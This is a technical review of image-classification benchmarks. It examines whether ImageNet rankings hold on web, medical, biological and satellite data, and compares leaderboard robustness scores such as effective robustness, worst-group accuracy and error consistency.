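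Counting may be an especially hard case. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 on altered pictures from five domains. GPT-5 was right on 15.1% of the counting questions and gave the expected but wrong answer on 84.5%, but it was right 85.1% of the time on pictures from industry.

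## Do leaderboard rankings hold in the places where models are used?

The model that ranked first on normal pictures fell behind two open models in the counting test with altered pictures. Few people need to count a rabbit's ears in an altered picture, so it matters more whether rankings hold for the jobs people do have, such as sorting camera-trap pictures or spotting diseased crops.

### The case for stable rankings

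Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other datasets, including images of food, flowers, aircraft and textures. They averaged each network's accuracy over the 12 datasets, in log odds, and correlated the average with its ImageNet accuracy. The correlation was 0.99 when they kept the features learned from ImageNet and trained only a simple classifier on top, and 0.96 when they fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset.

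The relationship was weaker for the same architectures trained from random weights, without ImageNet's images. The correlation was 0.55 overall and 0.86 on the larger datasets, but only 0.29 on the seven with fewer than 10,000 images, which is too low to distinguish from zero with so few networks.

The 0.99 correlation also depended on the researchers having retrained every network with the same settings. With the developers' published versions, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. Some developers had used settings such as label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less confident. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but they lowered accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as the gap between the best and worst ImageNet networks. Leaderboards rank models as their developers publish them, so a small lead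 may come from a setting that lowers accuracy elsewhere. The settings mattered much less when Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network.

In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) collected new pictures, without anyone looking at them, for ImageNet's classes. They searched the captions of 400 million LAION images for the class names and kept images whose captions were close enough in meaning to the class's dictionary definition. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images from 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet, and they lost another 5 to 10 points when each class was weighted by its frequency in LAIONet.

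Shirali and Hardt think the drop came from how the images were selected. A caption gives little information about how a picture looks, so choosing by caption keeps most of the variety within a class. ImageNet's annotators saw the pictures and could reject a chair that didn't look like a typical chair. In almost two thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's, and models did worse in the classes where the difference was larger. ImageNetV2 also became more like LAIONet when it included pictures that fewer workers had selected.

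Freiesleben and Zezulka count LAIONet among the datasets where scores fell but rankings stayed stable. Most of the highly accurate models lost at least 10 points, near the top of the range of losses, so the loss probably grew as models improved. Gains on LAIONet may therefore have been smaller than gains on ImageNet.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed the classes as well. They built a dataset about the size of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, and made it as different as they could in other ways. They chose classes that ImageNet lacks, such as "cleats" and "batter", and picked the images by caption alone from a larger version of LAION, so many labels are wrong. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

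They then trained nine architectures from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to recent vision transformers and convolutional networks. They already knew the order on ImageNet and could have kept adjusting the settings until each model ranked where they expected, so they fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every architecture the same budget.

The nine models finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt also report that the relative improvements matched. When they divided each model's accuracy by AlexNet's, the ratios for the two datasets lay close to a line with a slope of 1.01. But this match depends on measuring gains as ratios, as comparing the worst and best models shows.

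| | ImageNet | ImageNot (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy | 57% | 40% |
| EfficientNetV2's accuracy | 85% | 60% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Gain in percentage points | 28 | 20 |
| Mistakes removed | 65% | 33% |

Wrong labels in ImageNot limit how high any model can score, which probably partly explains the smaller gain in the last two rows. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about the order of the models than about the size of the improvements. It also tests architectures rather than finished models, because each network was trained on ImageNot's own training images.

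### What a correct order is good for

Salaudeen and Hardt argue that a benchmark's main function should be to rank models reliably. Let *s* be a model's benchmark score and *h*(*s*) its performance on another task. If *h* always rises with *s*, the model with the highest score is also the best at that task. An engineer can then choose between two designs by comparing their scores, without knowing the exact form of *h*.

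Throughout the 2010s, researchers kept the designs that did better on ImageNet. The ImageNot results suggest that they would have kept the same designs if they had competed on a very different dataset. If so, ImageNet was a good guide for engineering even though its scores were too high, and a benchmark of this kind may not need carefully checked labels.

A hospital can't tell from a ranking alone whether the best model is good enough to use, or whether it is worth replacing the old one. If *h* is nearly flat, ten more points on the leaderboard might add only a tenth of a point in the hospital, and the money would be better spent on more training images. The ranking is also less likely to hold when *h* is flat, because small differences unrelated to the benchmark can then decide which model performs best.

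### Household objects around the world

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, measured this slope for photographs that people around the world took of objects in their own homes. They tested 98 models, including large CLIP models, on DollarStreet, which has 38,000 images from 54 countries, and GeoDE, which has 61,000 from six regions. They matched the categories to ImageNet's classes so they could test the models without retraining. The table gives the slope and fit of a straight line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on each test set.

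| Test set | Points gained per point on ImageNet | Variation the line accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 0.53 | 93% |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 | 99% |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 90% |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 74% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 75% |

Richards and colleagues summarize this as up to 2.5 times as much progress on the standard robustness tests as on the household photographs, and the slopes in the table imply a slightly higher ratio. Both ImageNet and its usual shifted test sets therefore overstated the gains on these photographs. But the linear relationship with ImageNet accuracy fits DollarStreet better than it fits ObjectNet, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. Models that were clearly better on ImageNet were nearly always better on DollarStreet too, though by a smaller margin.

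The average also doesn't show how accuracy differed between regions. On DollarStreet, models were most accurate on European homes and least accurate on African ones. Accuracy improved in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe, and the gap between them more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. Most of that growth came early, since the ResNets in the study already had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE the gap was smaller, at 5.0 and 6.5 points for the same models, and ImageNet accuracy didn't predict the size of the gap.

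We should expect the gap to widen somewhat as models improve if they start out poor everywhere. Suppose the odds of a correct answer are always twice as high for European photographs as for African ones. A model that gets 20% right in Europe then gets 11% right in Africa, and a model that gets 60% right in Europe gets 43% right in Africa. The gap grows from 9 points to 17, although the relative disadvantage is the same. The gap would still be just as much of a problem for people in Africa, but newer models may not be especially biased toward Europe. In early experiments, Richards and colleagues cut the gap by more than two thirds on both collections by retraining only the last layer of a model on more representative data.

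### Pictures taken for a purpose

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) reached a less reassuring conclusion than Kornblith had in his first study. They pointed out that all 12 datasets in that study had come from the web, often through keyword searches on sites like Flickr. They instead chose six datasets that experts had collected for practical tasks, and fine-tuned 19 models on each, with extensive tuning. The models ranged from AlexNet to modern networks with 83% accuracy on ImageNet.

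Across the full range of ImageNet scores, models that scored higher tended to do better elsewhere too. The table includes only models that scored above 70% on ImageNet, with every metric rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Points gained per point on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.17 | 0.11 |
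| Melanoma in photographs of skin | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Eye disease in retinal scans | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Better ImageNet models may do no better on another task simply because it is so easy that every decent model scores near the maximum. This is probably what happened with the satellite images, where every model above 60% on ImageNet scored at least 98.5%. It doesn't explain the retinal scans, where models had room to improve. Changes such as stronger data augmentation and additional training images raised scores there by at least 3 points, while an architecture ten points better on ImageNet scored about a tenth of a point higher.

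Kornblith's first study found a strong correlation even though its networks spanned only nine percentage points of ImageNet accuracy, so the narrow range of models isn't the main explanation either. That study averaged over 12 datasets, which raises the correlation by evening out the peculiarities of each. But Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt also found a strong relationship on CIFAR-10 alone, using their own procedure. They also ruled out the number of classes, the size of the training sets and the size of the models as explanations. They concluded that ImageNet accuracy is a good guide to accuracy on other datasets from the web, but a poorer guide for many images from elsewhere.

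For five of the six tasks, a model's average performance on the other practical tasks helped predict its score even after accounting for ImageNet accuracy. Some models seem better suited to practical images in general, and the ImageNet ranking doesn't fully identify them.

*BioBench*, the set of nine biology tasks on which performance had a rank correlation of only 0.55 with ImageNet accuracy, shows a similar pattern for more recent models. The table shows the best model from each family that exceeds 75% on ImageNet. BioBench scores are averages over the nine tasks, most of which use a metric that gives rare and common classes equal weight.

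| Model | ImageNet accuracy | BioBench score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 88.9% | 43.5 |
| SigLIP | 87.8% | 42.0 |
| DINOv2 | 86.7% | 41.7 |
| AIMv2 | 86.7% | 36.9 |
| CLIP | 83.9% | 36.7 |
| BioCLIP 2 (trained on pictures of organisms) | 80.0% | 41.7 |

SigLIP 2 leads on both ImageNet and these tasks, so a biologist who picked the top ImageNet model would have done well. But ImageNet accuracy does not predict that DINOv2 is nearly five points better than AIMv2 on these tasks, or that BioCLIP 2 is as good as DINOv2.

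*BioBench* concludes that ImageNet accuracy stops predicting performance on scientific tasks once models pass 75% on ImageNet. Among those models, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and task performance is 0.42 over all nine tasks, and below 0.25 on three tasks that the study examined separately. One passage in the paper instead describes a fall from 0.82 to 0.55. But the evidence for a threshold at 75% is weak. So few models are above it that the 95% confidence interval around 0.42 runs from 0.15 to 0.65, which includes the correlation for all models.

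Correlations also fall whenever someone removes the weakest candidates. For a straight-line relationship with correlation *r*, reducing the spread of ImageNet scores to a fraction *u* of its original size changes the correlation to

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If *r* is 0.55 and *u* is 0.7, the result is 0.42. The cutoff removed models with ImageNet accuracies as low as 34%, so it probably reduced the spread by at least that much. ImageNet accuracy may become less useful as the candidates become more alike, without any sudden change at 75%. Still, 0.42 is more relevant to a biologist, who would be choosing among the better models.

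*BioBench* estimates that ImageNet ranks the worse of two models higher 22% of the time overall and 30% of the time above the cutoff. These estimates are probably too low, because the paper calculates them as (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. That formula is exact for a different measure, Kendall's tau, which is usually smaller. If the scores follow a bell curve, the same correlations imply rates of about 31% and 36%.

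The setup of *BioBench* may also have weakened the relationship between the two rankings. It tested published models by training a simple classifier on fixed features, and Kornblith and colleagues had found no significant correlation under those conditions even on web images. Fine-tuning might bring the rankings closer together.

### Satellite images

In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner (2026) tested eight models pretrained on satellite data. Each of the 11 tasks pairs an ordinary test set with a shifted one from another region, period or sensor. The abstract reports that models did 15–20% worse on the shifted data on average, regardless of size, architecture or training method. General vision models, and models trained only on labeled images for the task, were about as robust as the satellite models.

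This is strong evidence that the ordinary scores are too high, but not that the rankings are wrong, since the models' scores seem to have dropped by similar amounts. Doerksen and Kerner report that no model was consistently the most robust. With full fine-tuning, each of the top three had the highest effective robustness on one or two of the five types of shift. But a model can have the highest effective robustness without being the most accurate.

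Corley et al. (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, provide more direct evidence that model rankings can change. They simulated physical disturbances in satellite images and varied the amount of training data. Rankings shifted substantially under most of the conditions they tried. Since the disturbances were simulated, the result may not hold for real changes in sensor or weather.

### Distant models and close competitors

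Much of the apparent conflict between these studies disappears once one considers how far apart the models are. Suppose performance on a job rises by *b* points for each point on ImageNet, with additional random variation between models that has a standard deviation of *e*. If two models are *d* points apart on ImageNet, the probability that the job reverses their order is

Φ(−*bd* / (*e*√2)).

If *b* is 0.5 and *e* is 2 points, two models 20 points apart reverse order about once in 5,000 cases, but two models 2 points apart do so 36% of the time. The same relationship can therefore preserve the ranking of models from across a decade and still be little help in choosing among this year's leaders. The architectures in ImageNot span 28 points on ImageNet, although a few are close together, while the six leading models on BioBench span nine.

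The studies also rank different things. ImageNot compares architectures trained on the same images, whereas most of the models in BioBench were trained on different datasets, so differences in their performance may come from the data. Richards and colleagues tested models without retraining, while Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt fine-tuned theirs on the new task. Accuracy on the line concerns models tested on new data without retraining, so even if it held perfectly, it might not explain Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt's result.

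After the early networks, a decade of architectures with better ImageNet accuracy brought almost no improvement on retinal scans and cassava leaves. Neither close competition nor different training data explains this. These results contradict the claim that ImageNet rankings hold for image classification in general, but not the narrower claim that the rankings hold for photographs from the web.

### From a score to a claim about image classification

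How far a ranking should extend is the kind of question that Freiesleben and Zezulka try to make precise in the version of their paper that the journal *Philosophy of Science* published in 2026. They borrow from validity theory, which psychologists developed to decide what one may conclude from the results of an intelligence test or a school exam. On this approach, a benchmark isn't valid or invalid in itself. What can be valid is a particular conclusion *I*, drawn from the measurements *M*(*F*) on a set of models *F* with the help of assumptions *A*:

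*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*.

Researchers should state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions it depends on, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka identify three steps for the conclusion that progress on ImageNet is progress in image classification.

| Step | What it concludes | Sufficient conditions |
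|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The score or rank holds for new data of the same kind | The test data are independent of the models, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It also holds on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is similar across related problems and data, and scores on one metric are informative about scores on others |
| Conceptualization | It also holds for the task itself | The benchmark's problem captures the task, the data represent the classes, and the metric reflects success at the task |

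Each step relies on the ones before it, so one failed step can invalidate the conclusion. The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and weaker ones may be enough for a more modest claim.

Freiesleben and Zezulka consider generalization well supported for ImageNet. The test set is large, and the models kept their order on ImageNetV2 even though years of reuse had violated strict independence. Independence is harder to establish for current models. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt compares a model trained on the web to a student who may have crammed for the exam, and so may beat a better student who didn't. He recommends fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that this made contradictory rankings of language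 models agree more closely. Fine-tuning may not be enough for vision models, because Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt fine-tuned every model on each task and the rankings still differed from ImageNet's.

Scores do not carry over to new data, and they fall sharply even when the data is similar. Freiesleben and Zezulka think rankings do carry over, citing the work of Kornblith and colleagues, LAIONet and ImageNot. Rankings also stay largely the same whether one counts the model's first guess, its first five guesses, or any correct label. The size of the gains depends more on the metric, as Beyer and colleagues found with their new labels. On the melanoma task, the metric affected the ranking too. The models followed ImageNet's ranking more closely in accuracy than in the competition's own metric, which measures how well a model ranks malignant spots above harmless ones. Fewer than one in ten of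 the spots were malignant, so a model could be highly accurate while missing most of the malignant ones.

Conceptualization depends more on argument than on measurement. In ImageNet's favor, it covers 1,000 classes from an established dictionary of English nouns, and its makers tried to vary the size, pose and lighting of the objects. But the classes reflect the web and the English language, each image has only one official label, and the top-5 metric can reward strange answers. For an image of a miniature schnauzer, a model gets full credit for guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", but no credit for guessing two other breeds of schnauzer and things that really are in the street behind the dog.

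Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a poor basis for claims about error rates in image classification generally, but a better one for claims about rankings. They agree with Salaudeen and Hardt that rankings are enough to track engineering progress. By their own method, though, the conclusion should be narrower. They treat essentially every version of image classification as relevant to the extrapolation step, which must include retinal scans, diseased leaves and plankton, but the evidence they cite for stable rankings comes mostly from web images. That evidence supports using ImageNet to rank clearly different models on photographs like those on the web, but not to choose among close competitors for use in a clinic or at a field station.

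When a ranking is used to choose a model for a particular purpose, Freiesleben and Zezulka also require that the rule for choosing reflect what the user values, treat relevant groups fairly, and not harm the wider system. The DollarStreet results are relevant to fairness. A company that always bought the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy would usually have improved its service in both Europe and Africa, but widened the gap between them.

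## Which robustness score should a leaderboard report?

A company that wants the most correct answers may need a different model from a company that wants to serve Europe and Africa equally well. But a leaderboard ranks its models in one order, and which model comes first depends on the score the leaderboard uses.

This example uses three invented models. As in the earlier examples, we assume that ordinary models follow the line logit(shifted) = logit(in-distribution) − 0.6. Worst-group accuracy here is a model's accuracy on the kind of shifted image where it does worst.

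| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop (points) | Shifted accuracy predicted by the line | Effective robustness | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 | 68.7% | +6.3 | 40% |
| B | 90% | 78% | 12 | 83.2% | −5.2 | 55% |
| C | 85% | 74% | 11 | 75.7% | −1.7 | 60% |

B has the highest shifted accuracy, A has the smallest drop and the highest effective robustness, and C has the highest worst-group accuracy. But A also has the lowest worst-group accuracy, B has the largest drop and the lowest effective robustness, and C has the lowest shifted accuracy.

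### Shifted accuracy

B is the most accurate model on both test sets, so a buyer whose photographs resemble any mixture of the two should choose it, whatever the reason for its lead.

Developers can raise a model's accuracy on shifted images by training it on the shift used in the test. For example, the model that Li and colleagues trained on LAION-C's own distortions improved from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines distortion, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures of the same 16 classes fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. Its drop shrank and its effective robustness must have risen too, so no formula based on the two accuracies can detect this kind of training. The training would help a buyer whose pictures have that distortion, but anyone else needs to know what the model was trained on.

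### The drop and effective robustness

A model that ignores the picture and guesses at random has no drop in accuracy. Replacing only half of B's answers with random guesses among 1,000 classes would also shrink its drop. Its in-distribution accuracy would fall to about 45% and its shifted accuracy to about 39%, which would halve the drop from 12 points to 6.

The sabotage also raises B's effective robustness from −5.2 to +8.0, because the line predicts 31.0% shifted accuracy for a model with 45% in-distribution accuracy. That would put B ahead of A, even though B's shifted accuracy has fallen by 39 points. This is why Taori and colleagues also require positive relative robustness.

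Ordinary training choices can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy, as guessing half the time does, though to a lesser degree. Andreassen and colleagues trained networks on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, either the hardest ones or a random selection. Training on the hardest images gave higher peak effective robustness on the replicated test set but lower accuracy on the original one. Stopping fine-tuning early has a similar effect.

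Effective robustness is most useful to a method developer, who wants to know whether a new technique did more than raise general accuracy. The developer has the same network with and without the technique, so relative robustness is also easy to compute. A leaderboard often receives only the finished model, without a version that omits the technique. Sorting these models by effective robustness alone would rank some of them higher because they are inaccurate.

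### Worst-group accuracy

An average can hide a group of images on which a model nearly always fails. If acc_g(*f*) is the accuracy of model *f* on group *g*, worst-group accuracy is

min over *g* of acc_g(*f*).

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Each pairing of bird and background is a group, and the smallest of the four, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so that it has enough of the rare pairings to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training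 set, so a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 points.

They compared standard training with group DRO, which minimizes the average error of whichever group is doing worst. These are some of their results for a ResNet-50 that had already learned from ImageNet:

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
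| Standard, with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, with the same penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, with the penalty and more emphasis on small groups | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The two standard models are only 1.6 points apart on average accuracy but almost 39 points apart on the worst group. The first had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so its failure appeared only on new images. Group DRO has the same problem, because once a network fits every training image, no group has training errors left to reduce. On the hair-color task CelebA, group DRO without a strong penalty got 41.1% on the worst group, the same as standard training. The penalty stops the network from fitting every training image, so group DRO can trade higher error on some groups for lower error on others.

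In the last row of the table, putting more emphasis on small groups raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.9. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who is choosing. In the invented example, suppose that the same group is worst for both B and C and makes up a tenth of the shifted test set. B is then right on 80.6% of the other images and C on 75.6%, so C is right more often only if over half of a buyer's images come from that group. Most buyers would choose B. A regulator deciding whether a product is acceptable for every group of patients has more reason to look at the worst group, and probably to require a minimum accuracy instead of a ranking.

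A leaderboard that reports worst-group accuracy should also report average accuracy. The CelebA model with 41.1% accuracy on its worst group averaged 94.8%, yet a coin flip would get 50% on every group and rank above it by worst-group accuracy alone. The score also depends on how the images are grouped. If a model is right on all waterbirds on water and 60% of those on land, its accuracy on the two groups merged in their training proportions is 98%. Dividing the images into more groups lowers the score, partly by chance. With ten groups of 100 images and a true accuracy of 80% on each, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 74%.

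The greatest practical obstacle is labeling the groups. This was easy for Waterbirds because its makers chose the backgrounds themselves. For other datasets, someone must first suspect that an attribute such as background or gender matters, then record it for each test image. Group DRO also needs group labels for the training images, though these can be rough. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct labels and 37.8% for standard training. Measuring that accuracy still required the correct labels. Groups that nobody can describe, such as the sets of chest X-rays that OODSelect found, can't be scored this way.

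Waterbirds is still in use. *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Chew and Wang, 2026) starts with 4,500 labeled images and lets an algorithm choose 500 more for people to label. Its method doesn't need group labels in training, and it treats each new batch as a test of how well the model generalizes instead of just adding the batch to the training set. With one way of choosing images, the method raised accuracy on the Waterbirds pictures that break the correlation from 39.1% to 69.0%. The main results give only this minority-group accuracy, so they don't show whether accuracy on the other pictures fell.

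A high worst-group score on one dataset may not carry over to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, a 2024 study, compared published worst-group results for many methods. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another spurious correlations benchmark, and scores on the two were negatively correlated. The spread of scores was similar on both, so the disagreement wasn't caused by one benchmark becoming too easy to distinguish between methods.

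### Distance from human performance

Human performance is a reference point that doesn't depend on a collection of other models. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The task was to choose among 16 categories, such as chair, dog and airplane. Because several people saw the same images, the researchers could compare individual mistakes as well as accuracy.

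Their first measure is the squared difference between a model's accuracy and a person's, averaged over people and conditions. A model therefore scores worse the further its accuracy is from people's, even if it is more accurate than they are. If people get 75% of the shifted images right in the invented example, A matches them exactly, C is one point away and B is three points away, so B ranks last even though it is the most accurate.

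Two equally accurate observers can fail on entirely different images. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide beyond chance. Let *o* be the proportion of images that both get right or both get wrong, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their accuracies. Agreement by chance is

*e* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂),

and error consistency is

κ = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80% of images. They would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (84 − 68)/(100 − 68), or 0.5. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

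The best models of 2021 matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 datasets but still made different mistakes. On the 12 datasets where models were more accurate than people, the more robust models didn't make more human-like mistakes. On the other five, which included sketches and silhouettes, accuracy was almost perfectly correlated with error consistency. Most models made similar mistakes to one another, even when their designs differed greatly. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts. In support, they found that two very different networks trained on the same images agreed more than two copies of one network trained on different images.

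*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) showed that error consistency (κ) has serious problems as a leaderboard score. One is that it can't be high when the person's and the model's accuracies are far apart. If a person is right on 80% of images and a model on 95%, κ can reach only 0.35, even if the model errs only on images the person also gets wrong, and a perfect model would score zero.

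The other problem is noise. Even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference that Geirhos and colleagues found between people and machines. Klein and colleagues resampled the 2021 data many times. The overall gap between people and models remained, but every model's interval overlapped its neighbors', and about 6% of pairs changed order in a typical resample. They found the same weakness in Brain-Score, which uses these human data to help rank models by their resemblance to the brain. Any model ranked second to tenth on this measure could have been the second best. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and accuracies of around 75%.

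In 2025, Li and colleagues measured error consistency (κ) on LAION-C and got values between 0 and 0.4, about the same range as for older models on other images. They concluded that models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like. This is harder to judge because differences in accuracy limit how high κ can be. On the checkerboard distortion, for example, the average person's overall accuracy was 53.1% and the best model's was 97.2%, so κ could not exceed about 0.06, whatever strategy the model used.

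The human score also depends on the test conditions. Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a patterned image to interrupt the viewer's processing, because they wanted a fair comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass. They acknowledge that people might do better with more time. The people who labeled ImageNetV2 had a guide and no time limit. A developer could make a model look closer to human performance, or beyond it, by comparing it with people who saw each image only briefly.

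The choice of test images also matters. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, a 2020 paper, reexamined an experiment that cropped or blurred pictures in small steps until most people could no longer recognize the object. The last step lowered human recognition by 71 percentage points but machine recognition by only 14. When a network was used instead of people to find the crops where recognition failed, the network had the larger drop.

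Error consistency is most useful to scientists who want a model of human vision. A hospital may even prefer a low value, because a doctor who checks the model's answers is more likely to catch its mistakes on images that doctors find easy.

### Scoring quality and stability separately

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) proposes two scores instead of one. It studies trajectory prediction, forecasting where vehicles and other road users will move next, but the scoring problem is the same. It divides about 45,000 recorded driving scenes in three ways, each time holding out an unusual kind of scene for testing. One test set has many irrelevant road users, another has more dangerous situations, and the third has unfamiliar road layouts.

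Both scores compare a model's error with a reference error. For an error measure *m*, the ratio is

*m*(reference)/*m*(model),

so a value above 1 means that the model beats the reference. Navarro and colleagues compute this ratio for familiar and unfamiliar scenes, take the square root of the product, and average over five error measures. For quality, the reference is a simple model that sees only the past path of the vehicle it has to predict. For stability, it is the same model design trained and tested on a random division of the scenes. The table averages their results over the three unusual test sets.

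| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Simple reference model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The simple model is the most stable because it had little accuracy to lose, and it is by far the worst predictor. The two rankings are nearly opposite, but this may not hold in general, since there were only five models, each trained once per test set.

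Stability can be misleading even when the metric measures safety. AutoBot's predicted paths came too close to another road user 2.2% of the time in familiar scenes and 3.2% of the time in the dangerous ones. Wayformer's rate rose from 5.2% to 6.6%. AutoBot's rate increased by a larger percentage, but in the dangerous scenes it was still less than half of Wayformer's.

Stability also mixes robustness with the difficulty of the scenes. The simple model's stability was above 1 because the unfamiliar road layouts were mostly straight roads, where it made smaller errors than on ordinary scenes. A weakness of quality is that it depends on the choice of reference model. Navarro and colleagues regard that choice as an open problem.

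### One number or several

The case for a single score is that a buyer has to choose a single model. A leaderboard with several scores also lets several developers claim first place, each advertising the score on which its model leads. If the organizers fix one score in advance, developers can't pick a favorable one after seeing the results.

But combining several measures into one number requires weights, and which model wins can depend on the weights chosen. Geirhos and colleagues rank models by their average rank on three measures, but stress that their benchmark is meant to produce insights instead of winners. A, B and C tie on average rank across shifted accuracy, the drop and worst-group accuracy, since each comes first, second and third once. Adding effective robustness as a fourth measure puts A first and B last, although effective robustness is calculated from the same two accuracies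 as the drop. A combined number can also hide an important failure. In the driving study, Wayformer had the best quality score, but on all three unusual test sets its predicted paths came too close to other road users more often than the simple model's did.

A leaderboard could reasonably sort models by accuracy on a clearly described shift and show in-distribution accuracy and worst-group accuracy beside it. Readers can calculate the drop from the shifted and in-distribution accuracies, and effective robustness too if the leaderboard publishes its baseline line. Worst-group accuracy needs its own column wherever group labels exist, because readers can't calculate it from the other scores. Klein and colleagues would add a confidence interval for each score and an estimate of how stable the ranking is.

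Leaderboards should also publish each model's answer to every test image. Klein and colleagues could only approximate the uncertainty in Brain-Score because nobody had stored the models' individual answers. With published answers, a regulator could check a group the organizers hadn't thought of, and a hospital could count a model's mistakes on the kinds of image it expects to see.
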